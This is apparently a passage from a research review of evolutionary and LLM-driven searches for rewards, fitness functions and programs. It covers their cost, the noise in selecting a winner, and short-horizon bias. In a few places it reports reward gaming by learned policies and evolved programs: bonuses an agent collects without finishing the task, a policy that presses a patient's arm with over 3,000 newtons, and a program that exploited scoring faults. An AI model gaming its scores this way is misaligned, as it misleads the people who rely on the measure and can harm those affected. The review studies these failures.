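EvoNav and R²E both follow a script that determines which rewards the language model receives and what kind of change it makes. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, September 2026) gives most of these decisions to an agent. Its system, ARBO, stores the code, score, training curves and error messages of every reward in files. The agent searches these files with ordinary programming tools, keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, and writes as many new rewards as it chooses, up to a limit. A separate program trains the policies and scores them, and the agent cannot edit the records or the score. The one remaining scripted rule is a fixed schedule that determines when the agent refines the best reward and when it starts afresh.

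Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five scripted systems, all using the language model MiniMax-M2.7. On ten tasks for two robot hands, with 128 rewards per search, the average success rates were:

| System | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 91.8 |
| Eureka | 79.2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1 |
| RF-Agent | 70.7 |
| REvolve | 65.5 |
| R★ | 64.0 |

Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9% over the average of the five other systems. The gain over Eureka, the strongest of the five, is 12.6 percentage points, and two of the ten tasks account for about three fifths of it. Eureka beat the other four even though it is the oldest system in the table. Every search used the same random seed for training, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

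ARBO's advantage was largest on tasks where the score gave the least information. In one task, a policy has to keep a simulated power grid running for four weeks. Policies trained with ARBO's reward completed the most scenarios, those trained with ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and those trained with the other systems' rewards completed none. In traffic control, where delays are visible at every step, all the systems performed about equally.

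The agent's freedom alone doesn't explain the gain. When Li and colleagues gave the same task and budget to Codex, a standard coding agent, without ARBO's files or schedule, most of the gain on the power grid disappeared. The same happened when they removed fresh starts from ARBO's schedule. On every task they tried, removing the record of past results hurt performance more than removing the agent's notes. ARBO also used about 199,000 tokens per reward, compared with about 7,400 for Eureka, so their budgets were equal only in the number of rewards.

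### What the gains rest on

Each of these systems combines a language model's prior knowledge, a loop that learns from results, and a success measure. Comparisons between whole systems don't show much about which part matters, and they contradict one another. REvolve did much better than Eureka in Chang and colleagues' tests but much worse in Li and colleagues'. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on most collections of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped: keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked, summarising the feedback, ranking rewards by task success, and showing the language model the last four rounds.

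The language model's prior knowledge matters. ARBO gained almost nothing with a model that doesn't reason before answering. In EvoNav, the success rate ranged from 86.2% to 91.2% across five language models, compared with 84.3% for the hand-written reward in the same test. The best of the 16 rewards in R²E's first batch, before any evolution, scored 16.6 on the robot hand, compared with 11.4 for the experts' reward. Choosing the best one, however, required the success measure.

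A reward function written in a single attempt can also make an agent perform worse. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for small grid worlds. In one where the agent has to avoid lava, success fell from 64.4% without the extra reward to 38.2% with it. Some rewards were based on a misreading of the task's code, and others gave so many small bonuses that the agent could collect them without finishing the task.

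It is less clear how much the loop adds. Ma and colleagues called it "indispensable" because two rounds of 16 rewards beat 32 first attempts. That test supports the second round but says nothing about the third, fourth or fifth. Chang and colleagues varied both the number of rounds and the size of the batches, which allows a better comparison:

| Rounds × batch size | Total rewards | Ant | Robot hand | Opening a pen (success) |
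|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 90% |

Five rounds of eight rewards beat three rounds of 16 on every task, despite testing fewer rewards in total. This is good evidence that learning from results helps, beyond the benefit of more attempts. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) found an even larger effect with LIMEN, a system that evolves what the agent observes as well as its reward. On two grid worlds and two robot tasks, 30 independent attempts had average success rates between 0.8% and 21.5%, and even the best of the 30 fell far short of the evolved designs, which reached between 55% and 97%. But an agent that can't observe what it needs will fail with any reward, so the gap may be smaller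 when only rewards evolve.

Wang and colleagues reached a different result. At first their loop seemed to work, raising success in a grid world called KeyCorridor from 31.2% with a single attempt to 86.7%. But only the prompts for revising a reward described common mistakes. Wang and colleagues then added the same warnings and the same description of the task's code to the prompts for both the first attempt and the revisions, and repeated the test with three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing four rewards and keeping the best was also competitive with revising one.

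These results may be compatible. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, nearly all the variation in success came from which reward the language model wrote, and very little from the training that followed. In such a task, sampling a few more rewards from a good prompt can work as well as revising one. Lifting a pot with two robot hands, however, requires a reward with several terms in the right proportions, and finding those proportions takes training. Even there, revision has diminishing returns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms.

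All these searches also need a measure of success, and in most of them a person wrote it. Eureka's task scores are often a single line of code, far easier to write than a good reward, but they determine which rewards survive. The benchmark study tried to do without a human-written measure. In its system, ERA-U, a model that can interpret images watches the robot and rates how well it completed the task. ERA-U ranked above every earlier method except REvolve, although its designers had chosen its settings using the benchmark's own scores on four tasks. When they replaced the model's ratings with the benchmark's score and changed nothing else, the system came first overall.

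A policy can also score well on a written measure while behaving in ways people don't want. Two of the same researchers watched nine policies that had scored at least 75% on walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, and judged all of them unnatural. They also scripted policies that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A policy for scratching an itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Ma and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in 2023. When a person described how a humanoid's running should improve, the resulting robot was slower than the one with the best task score, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the slower one.

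In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) point out that, besides designing the reward, engineers spend much of their effort choosing what a robot observes, which actions it can take and how the simulator behaves. Eureka, EvoNav, R²E and ARBO leave those choices to people and search only for the reward.

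## Does the outer search learn enough to repay its cost?

An outer search usually gets very little information from each candidate it tries. Judging one fitness function or reward takes a whole inner search, which yields a single number that depends partly on luck. Sceptics say the same computation would often achieve more if people used it to improve a hand-written objective, tune a few settings, or make many independent attempts and keep the best.

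### What nesting costs

Suppose an outer search keeps 50 fitness functions and runs for 100 generations. Each inner run scores 10,000 candidate solutions, and the outer search averages five runs of each function. The total is

$$50 \times 100 \times 5 \times 10{,}000 = 250{,}000{,}000$$

evaluations, compared with 10,000 for one ordinary run. If an evaluation takes a millisecond, the ordinary run takes ten seconds and the nested search takes almost three days. A third level of the same size, like the ones Schmidhuber proposed in 1987, would multiply the cost by 25,000 again. That makes 6.25 trillion evaluations, or about 200 years. More processors would shorten the wait, but the amount of computation would be the same.

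The two-level search should therefore be compared with 25,000 ordinary runs. Someone who needs one good solution can run a search with a hand-written fitness function 25,000 times and keep the best result. If the results follow a bell curve, the best will be about four standard deviations above the average, which would be hard for an evolved fitness function to beat. Repetition doesn't help when every run gets stuck in the same way, as Sipper and colleagues' maze robots did, but the remedy there, a hand-written score for novelty, also took little compute.

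The search for the best reward in the Boxes world was much larger. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards and reported averages over 200 sampled environments. If every reward went through 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the constant condition took 108 billion steps. The step condition, with lifetimes twice as long, took 216 billion. They also repeated the search for several combinations of learning rate and exploration, so the real total is a multiple of these 324 billion steps. They wanted to find out what good rewards look like and said they were not concerned with the search's efficiency. Their search was exhaustive, and an evolutionary search would test far fewer rewards.

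### How selection flatters a lucky candidate

The outer search can also choose the wrong fitness function, because inner runs with the same fitness function vary in their results. The standard deviation of an average over $n$ runs is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single run, or 0.45 times for five runs.

Now suppose that all 50 candidates are equally good. Their averages will still differ, and selection will pick the highest. For 50 independent draws from a bell curve, the highest lies on average

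$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 50\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{49}\,dx \approx 2.25$$

standard deviations above the mean. Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw falls below $x$. The formula adds up the chances that one of the 50 draws lands at $x$ while the other 49 land below it. The winner therefore looks $2.25 \times 0.45 \approx 1.0$ better than it is, and its whole lead is luck.

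If the candidates do differ, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in true quality, the two sources of variation add up:

$$0.2^2 + \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.24, \qquad \sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$$

The winner now appears $2.25 \times 0.49 \approx 1.10$ above the average candidate. True quality accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.24 variance, so on average only a sixth of that lead, about 0.18, is real. About one time in six, the winner is worse than the average candidate.

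More repeats make the choice better, but slowly:

| Runs per candidate | Total inner runs | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.29 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 250 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Even a perfect test would give a real lead of only 0.45. With a fixed budget of 250 runs, testing ten candidates 25 times each gives a real lead of 0.22, slightly better than testing 50 candidates five times each.

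Retesting the winner and ignoring its old scores removes the upward bias, so the new average centres on 0.18 instead of 1.10. But the average of five new runs has a standard error of 0.45, far too large to distinguish 0.18 from zero, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes 100 runs. Retesting only the winner also doesn't improve the choice; for that, the search has to retest several finalists and choose again.

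Keeping the better of two ordinary runs gains 0.56 on the same scale and takes 10,000 extra evaluations, while one generation of the outer search gains 0.18 and takes 2.5 million. This is the sceptics' strongest argument, but it covers only one round of selection. Small real gains can accumulate over 100 generations if mutation keeps producing better candidates, so noise slows an outer search without making it pointless. The gain from a better fitness function also recurs every time someone uses it.

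Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found winning programs whose scores were inflated. They compared ways of designing scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The questions came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and each search scored its scaffolds by running them through the questions three times. When they tested the winning scaffolds ten times, the scores fell. Based on these extra tests, a scaffold evolved by the program-search system ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the best of 50 that a model had written independently. On new questions, every search did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which requires no search.

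Reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 passes per question, over 20 times the usual compute. Gideoni and colleagues recommend testing every scaffold quickly and then testing the top 20% thoroughly, which they estimate takes half as much compute as testing every scaffold thoroughly. Independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as voting over ten answers when it used this procedure and a comparison that gave less weight to rare high scores.

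### Random settings

An outer search adds little to random guessing if good candidates are common. In *Investigating the Parameter Space of Evolutionary Algorithms*, researchers used a genetic algorithm to tune genetic programming. The outer search chose the population size, the number of generations, the rates of crossover and mutation, and how many candidates competed in each round of selection. After about two months and tens of thousands of runs, the researchers noticed that good settings kept turning up, often in the outer search's initial random population.

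They then dropped the outer search and drew settings at random. A setting counted as successful only if genetic programming reached high accuracy on every problem in a set.

| Problems | Required accuracy | Random settings tried | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five varied problems | 97% (93% for spam detection) | 2,693 | 110 |
| Ten easier classification problems | 97% | 2,610 | 207 |
| Ten harder classification problems | 88% | 5,432 | 48 |

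At these rates, random drawing would need about 120 runs on average to find a successful setting for the five varied problems, and about 1,100 for the ten harder ones. The smallest version of the outer search had 100 candidates and 50 generations, which allows up to 25,000 runs on the five problems.

The inner evolution was still necessary, because the researchers generated more than 250 million random solutions to the varied and harder problems and none met the standard. They also didn't compare the two ways of choosing settings with equal computation, and an outer search may find settings that far exceed the threshold. Selmar Smit and Gusz Eiben, for instance, had used one to improve an evolutionary algorithm they considered hard to improve. The result is also about tuning. A random population size often works, but a random fitness formula usually won't, and the researchers said the fitness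 function still needed careful design.

### Evolution against simple resampling

Studies of language models that write programs have made the comparison more directly. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling, which asks the model for separate programs and keeps the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second method showed the model earlier programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that had run without errors. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these results may be luck. In ten machine-learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat the specialised system AIDE in only two, while the second method did so in six.

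A better statement of the problem helped far more. For one inequality, where a lower value is better, all the methods improved the known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. This supports the sceptics, since people made the change. But it could also encourage supporters of meta-evolution, because it suggests that outer searches have been changing the wrong part.

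Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested hill sampling, which always asks the model to edit the best program so far. It set a record for published methods at packing 26 circles into a square, in under five hours on eight GPUs. With the same number of generated programs, it beat plain resampling on circle packing but not on a problem about sums and differences of sets. Plain resampling did better on circle packing than using evolution strategies to change the model's weights, which raised the average score but lowered the best one. The best score is the one that matters when the aim is a single discovery. Hill sampling is a very simple evolutionary algorithm, so these results are evidence against the extra machinery more than against evolution.

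The largest comparison, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 30 ways of organising such a search on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million generated programs. No method was best on every combination, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods. Early progress predicted the final result, and starting several methods, stopping the weak ones and giving their budget to the rest worked better than committing to one method at random. This supports adapting the search to the problem, as meta-evolution aims to do, but by choosing among existing strategies instead of evolving new ones.

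Comparisons based on few runs can also rank systems incorrectly. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each task. On one geometry problem, AdaEvolve had the best average result across runs, but EvoX, which evolves its own search strategy, came first when each system was judged by its best of 40 runs. Outer searches for learning rules are especially vulnerable to this problem. Goldie and colleagues note that researchers usually run such a search only once because it takes so much computation, and they also ran theirs once.

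### Paying by the token

Two searches that generate the same number of programs can still use different amounts of computation. A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and an evolutionary search has it read earlier programs before it writes a new one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, calculated the token use of 600 logged runs. Each program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens in an evolutionary search and between 4,000 and 6,000 when written independently. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of programs therefore gives evolution nearly six times the token budget.

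They repeated the comparison with the same number of tokens for each method and removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring. One such program had scored five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. The table shows each system's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, so 1.00 means evolution did no better.

| Model | Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
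|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | Broadcasting data between clouds | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | Scheduling transactions | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | Scheduling model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
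| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Broadcasting data between clouds | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scheduling transactions | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scheduling model servers | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving the result there, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt does almost as well. With Gemini, evolution won by 30% on average, and by more than half on the broadcasting task, so the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task. The GPT-5 mini results may also understate evolution's advantage, because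 independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks when the comparison ended, while evolution was still getting better.

The comparison between EvoX and OpenEvolve matters most for meta-evolution, because OpenEvolve's search strategy is fixed. EvoX scored higher in eight of the ten rows, tied in one and lost in one, and the differences were usually less than 0.1. These figures include the tokens that EvoX used to revise its strategy, so the outer search apparently repaid its cost by a small margin. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, and most of the differences in the runs with GPT-5 mini are small enough to be due to chance.

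EvoX also avoids most of the multiplication in the first calculation, because Liu and colleagues designed it to evolve the strategy and the solutions together in one run with one fixed budget.

### Spreading the cost over many uses

The main reply to the sceptics is that an outer search has to run only once, while people can use its result many times. If the search costs $C$ and its result lowers the cost of each later use from $c_{\text{old}}$ to $c_{\text{new}}$, it breaks even after

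$$N = \frac{C}{c_{\text{old}} - c_{\text{new}}}$$

uses. In the example with 250 million evaluations, a fitness function that halves the cost of an ordinary run saves 5,000 evaluations per use and breaks even after 50,000 uses. If it saves only a tenth, it needs 250,000 uses. Even a function that found the solution with no work at all would need 25,000.

These numbers fall quickly when the search is smaller. A search that tests 80 candidates once each, about as many as one run of Eureka, takes 800,000 evaluations. If its result also halves the evaluations needed in each later use, the search breaks even after 160 uses. Goldie and colleagues report that searches in which language models propose learning rules typically test tens of candidates, while the evolutionary search that found the optimiser Lion tested 30,000 in a single run. But the language model needed a good existing rule to start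 from, and it failed when a rule had many unfamiliar inputs.

Shorter tests also lower $C$. EvoNav screens rewards before any full training, and *BiERL* describes scoring settings after one step of inner learning instead of a complete run. BiERL also trains the outer level once on a simple task and reuses it as the starting point for harder ones. Such short tests risk favouring settings that help immediately over ones that help later.

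Rezk and colleagues point out that an outer search has already found good solutions to its own training tasks, so a learned optimiser can make up for the computation used to train it only by working well on new tasks. VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months to train. If it made all training four times as fast, it would save three quarters of the computation and break even after replacing about 5,300 TPU-months of ordinary training. If it saved 10%, it would have to replace 40,000 TPU-months, and Rezk and colleagues found no consistent saving in training time. By contrast, one of the small learned optimisers of 2026 took less computation to train than tuning AdamW for a single image task. If it performs as well as the tuned AdamW, using it once instead of tuning AdamW makes up for the computation used to train it.

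*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) measured the break-even point for agents designed by a language model. It added the cost of designing the agents to the cost of answering each question, and compared the cost per correct answer with that of human-designed agents. On average, the best human-designed agents scored 49.0% on held-out questions. Agents that the model designed without seeing its earlier attempts scored 55.9%, compared with 55.2% when it saw the best earlier attempts and 52.2% when it saw all of them.

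The designed agents also cost more to run, so a better score didn't guarantee a saving. The independently designed agents became cheaper per correct answer after about 15,000 questions on two of the four question sets, but never did on the other two. The agents from evolutionary selection didn't break even on any of the four.

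## Does a good score during the search predict success later and on other tasks?

An outer search is worth the computation only if what it finds keeps working after the search ends, in longer runs and on new tasks. The outer score measures only how well a candidate did with a particular run length, set of tasks and learner, and selection favours whatever does well under those conditions.

### What pays now

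The mutation rate is a simple test case because a high rate does harm at once, while its benefits come later. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a high rate lowers the quality of the offspring, but a population without mutations can't improve. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) studied this trade-off in Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each program had 100 instructions, and its speed doubled for each rewarded logical operation it could perform.

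The researchers first tried 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, and ran each 50 times for about 15,000 generations. A rate of about 4.64 produced the fittest populations. They then let every program inherit its parent's rate with small random changes. In populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best one and kept falling. In populations that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed more than 100 times below the best.

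| Mutation rate | Final fitness (power of ten) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

The gap between the first two rows is a factor of about seven billion, equivalent to 33 doublings of speed.

To find the cause, Clune and colleagues set programs with the best mutation rate, 4.64 mutations per copy, against identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs, although they could not improve. At the best rate, fewer than one copy in 100 is exact, and harmful mutations in the rest lower fitness immediately.

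The size of this effect depends on the landscape, meaning how fitness changes from one program to its neighbours. Clune and colleagues built a simpler world where they could place a valley of low fitness between two peaks. The environment changed every 300 generations, so the population repeatedly had to move to the other peak. With no valley or a narrow one, evolved mutation rates came close to the best fixed rate and performed slightly better. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose but the evolved rates fell.

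Programs with the best mutation rate still won most single contests. With a valley of width three, they beat programs with a quarter of that rate in 149 of 250 contests and lost 24, and the rest were undecided. When one of the best-rate programs started on the far side of the valley, they won 242 and lost none, so the risk came from waiting for a useful mutation. But the evolving populations went through 50 changes of environment, and a risk of about one in ten becomes serious when it recurs that often. Each fall in the mutation rate also lengthens the next wait, which favours a further fall.

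Selection can favour large mutations over small ones if they improve fitness soon enough. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a simulation of protein evolution by Earl and Deem in which selection favoured larger mutational changes when the fitness landscape shifted faster or further.

An outer search that scored each mutation rate on a complete run would have avoided the mistake. The comparison of 15 fixed rates did this, and it took 750 runs. Shortening the runs to save computation would have led the search to pick a rate that was too low, because the lowest rate produced the fittest populations before generation 50, and a rate of 2.2 was best between generations 50 and 230.

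### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found the same problem in neural network training. An outer search for good training settings may need thousands of inner runs, so researchers usually make those runs far shorter than real training. Wu and colleagues showed that the short runs favour learning rates that are much too small.

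They explained the bias with a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose slope the learner can see only approximately. A version with two numbers is enough to show how it works. Suppose a learner has to bring $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to zero, and its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.01)\,\theta_2^2$$

The bowl is steep in the direction of $\theta_1$ and 100 times shallower in the direction of $\theta_2$. At each step, the learner sees the slope as if the bottom of the bowl had moved by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. If $h$ is the steepness (1 or 0.01) and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, one step changes the expected square of each number from $\theta^2$ to

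$$(1-\alpha h)^2\,\theta^2 + \alpha^2 h^2$$

The first part shrinks as the learner makes progress, and the second is noise that the step adds. Let $\theta_1$ start at 1 and $\theta_2$ at about 31.6, so the steep direction contributes 0.5 to the loss and the shallow one 5.

| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best for the next step | 5.20 | 2.6 |
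| 1 throughout | 5.40 | 0.53 |
| 1, then smaller over the last ten steps | 5.40 | 0.08 |

The best learning rate for the next step starts at 0.55 and falls below 0.2 within ten steps, because a lower rate quickly reduces the noise in the steep direction. But the shallow direction accounts for most of the loss, and at such low rates the learner hardly moves along it. A rate of 1 leaves the steep direction noisy for 240 steps while the learner covers the distance along the shallow one, and the last ten steps then remove most of the noise.

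Wu and colleagues used 1,000 numbers instead of two, and also tuned momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. After 250 steps, the schedule tuned for the final result had a loss of 4.25, compared with 63.86 for the schedule that chose the best settings for one step at a time. Even the best fixed settings did better than that, with a loss of 42.19. The bias requires both noise and uneven steepness. Without noise, tuning for the next step worked as well as tuning for the result after 250 steps.

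Real networks behaved the same way. Tuning the learning rate of a small digit-recognition network for its loss after 100 steps left its training loss after 20,000 steps more than 1,000 times as high as with a schedule tuned for 20,000 steps. The gap in errors on new digits was smaller, but the network was still badly undertrained. Another experiment adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and the rate soon became so small that progress was very slow. Removing the noise from the look-ahead made the rate far too large instead.

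These outer searches used gradients, but the bias comes from the outer score, so an evolutionary search with the same score would also be biased. A stronger outer search can make the results worse. In some early trials, a weak search got stuck at settings that happened to work well, and a stronger one would have moved on to settings that did better in the short run but worse in the long run. Extra computation therefore helps only if some of it goes into longer inner runs, or into methods like that of Huang and colleagues, who start many inner runs from late checkpoints.

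### Judging a program by its descendants

Another remedy is to judge a candidate by how well its descendants perform. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) applied this to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades (an ancestor and all its descendants), and to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help in the long run.

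Such proofs are rarely practical, so two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, build on agents that score well on programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this kind of progress depends on skill at coding going together with skill at self-modification. But an agent can solve many tasks and still make poor changes to itself. Wang and colleagues therefore want to know how good an agent's best descendant will be:

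$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here $C(a)$ contains agent $a$ and all the descendants it will have by the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. The abbreviation stands for clade metaproductivity. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the system estimates it from the descendants that already exist:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

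Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 4 and 3, while agent B solves 5 and its children solve 6 and 7. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has solved 13 of 30 tasks and B's has solved 18, so B is more likely to be the next parent. The system also gives more tests to agents that do well, so their results count for more in the estimate. This moves the estimate from the clade's average towards the maximum in the definition.

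Wang and colleagues checked how well each system's guide predicted the score of an agent's best descendant. When calculating their own estimate, they left out the branch containing that descendant, because it would have revealed the score being predicted. The table shows the correlations on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

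| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Descendants were the better guide throughout, although their lead on SWE-bench is small without weighting. The effect on the final agents was also modest. All three systems started with an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and after up to 800 tests their agents solved 34 (Huxley-Gödel), 32 (Darwin Gödel) and 30 (SICA, which ran into repeated errors before using half its budget). The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but much of this difference may come from running changes and tests in parallel. The choice of language model matters more than the two-task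 gap between these machines. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a later system with another model solved 78.3% of the same 60 tasks, up from 56.7%.

Scoring an agent by its descendants involves a delay, because the system has to judge a new agent by its own results until some of its descendants have been tested. The method also relies on the benchmark to score every descendant, whereas the Red Queen Gödel Machine, described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), evolves a reviewer together with the coding agent.

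### Populations that get better at improving

A large population can favour good ancestors without keeping any record of them. In *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, Frans and Witkowski gave each genome two numbers. $X$ was its fitness, and $R$, which had no effect on that fitness, determined how far its children's $X$ could differ from its own. In one version, less fit genomes dwindled over several generations instead of disappearing at once, and $R$ rose steadily, so fitness grew faster and faster. In a greedy version, only the fittest genome survived and produced all 1,000 children of the next generation. This version did better at first, but $R$ showed no consistent trend.

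The greedy version fails because all the children have the same parent. The parent's $R$ determines how widely their fitness varies, so a child's own $R$ has no influence on which child is selected. It affects only the grandchildren, and by then the other children are gone. When several families survive side by side, those with a larger $R$ produce the fittest grandchildren and take over.

A second world had islands of fitness separated by areas of zero fitness, and the islands' values changed every ten generations. Genomes evolved to place a child either where they were or 9 to 10 units away, the distance to the next island. When the values never changed, genomes evolved to mutate as little as possible. Frans and Witkowski then moved both kinds to a harder world, where only a tenth of the islands were good and none of those were near the centre. The genomes from the changing world did far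 better than those from the static world, which stayed stuck in the centre.

Clune and colleagues also used large populations, yet their mutation rates evolved in the wrong direction, probably because the improvements took too long to arrive. A population can select for the ability to improve if the improvement comes soon enough. A larger $R$ can help within two generations, and a single jump is enough to reach the next island, but crossing a wide valley can take so long that competitors with lower mutation rates take over first.

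The last experiment was a test on a new task. A simulated arm had to reach a point that moved every 50 generations. The researchers then gave each population 50 generations to adapt to a new point. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Where the population came from | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Large population, changing goals | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Large population, one fixed goal | −5.20 | −5.20 |
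| Greedy search, changing goals | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| Random drift | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| No earlier evolution | −2.24 | −9.98 |

Evolution with changing goals produced the best average by far, because its genomes rarely had bad offspring. But starting from scratch produced the best single controller, so the earlier evolution would not have helped an engineer who needed only one. Frans and Witkowski suggest that mutation had stopped in a part of the evolved networks that was slightly wrong.

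### Selecting for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley draw a more radical conclusion from the weakness of short-term scores. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that an objective can actively mislead a search, because the steps that lead to a solution may not resemble it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem grows with ambition, since the harder the goal, the less a candidate's score reveals about whether it is on the way there. Lehman and Stanley's answer is to ignore the objective during the search and select candidates that behave in new ways. The usual measure of novelty is

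$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the behaviours most similar to that of candidate $x$, and $d$ measures how different two behaviours are.

Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search clearly outperformed objective-based search at steering robots through mazes and at teaching a two-legged robot to walk. In an early version of the maze experiment, it also needed far fewer evaluations. On the harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal almost always failed. Sipper and colleagues' results on their easier maze are consistent with this.

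But someone still has to choose $d$. In a maze, an obvious choice is to compare where robots end up. Once robots have reached the places near the start, others must go further to count as new, so sooner or later one reaches the exit. If $d$ compared how often robots turned, the search could keep finding robots with new numbers of turns that never left the entrance. The choice of $d$ therefore builds in knowledge of the task, much as a fitness function does, and someone also has to recognise a solution when it appears. When there are too many different behaviours, novelty alone does not guide the search towards a solution, as on Frans and colleagues' 16-bit problem with random scores. An outer search could choose $d$ instead, but it would need an outer score.

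### Shortcuts that work only in practice

Even an outer search with long inner runs can pick a reward that fails elsewhere. Suppose a learner has to find food in a maze, and the only practice maze has its food in the east. A reward for moving east will do at least as well as a reward for eating, and often better, because the learner receives it at every step. Nothing in the outer score distinguishes the two. If the food lies in one of four directions at random, the chance that a single direction works in all of $m$ practice mazes is

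$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{m-1}$$

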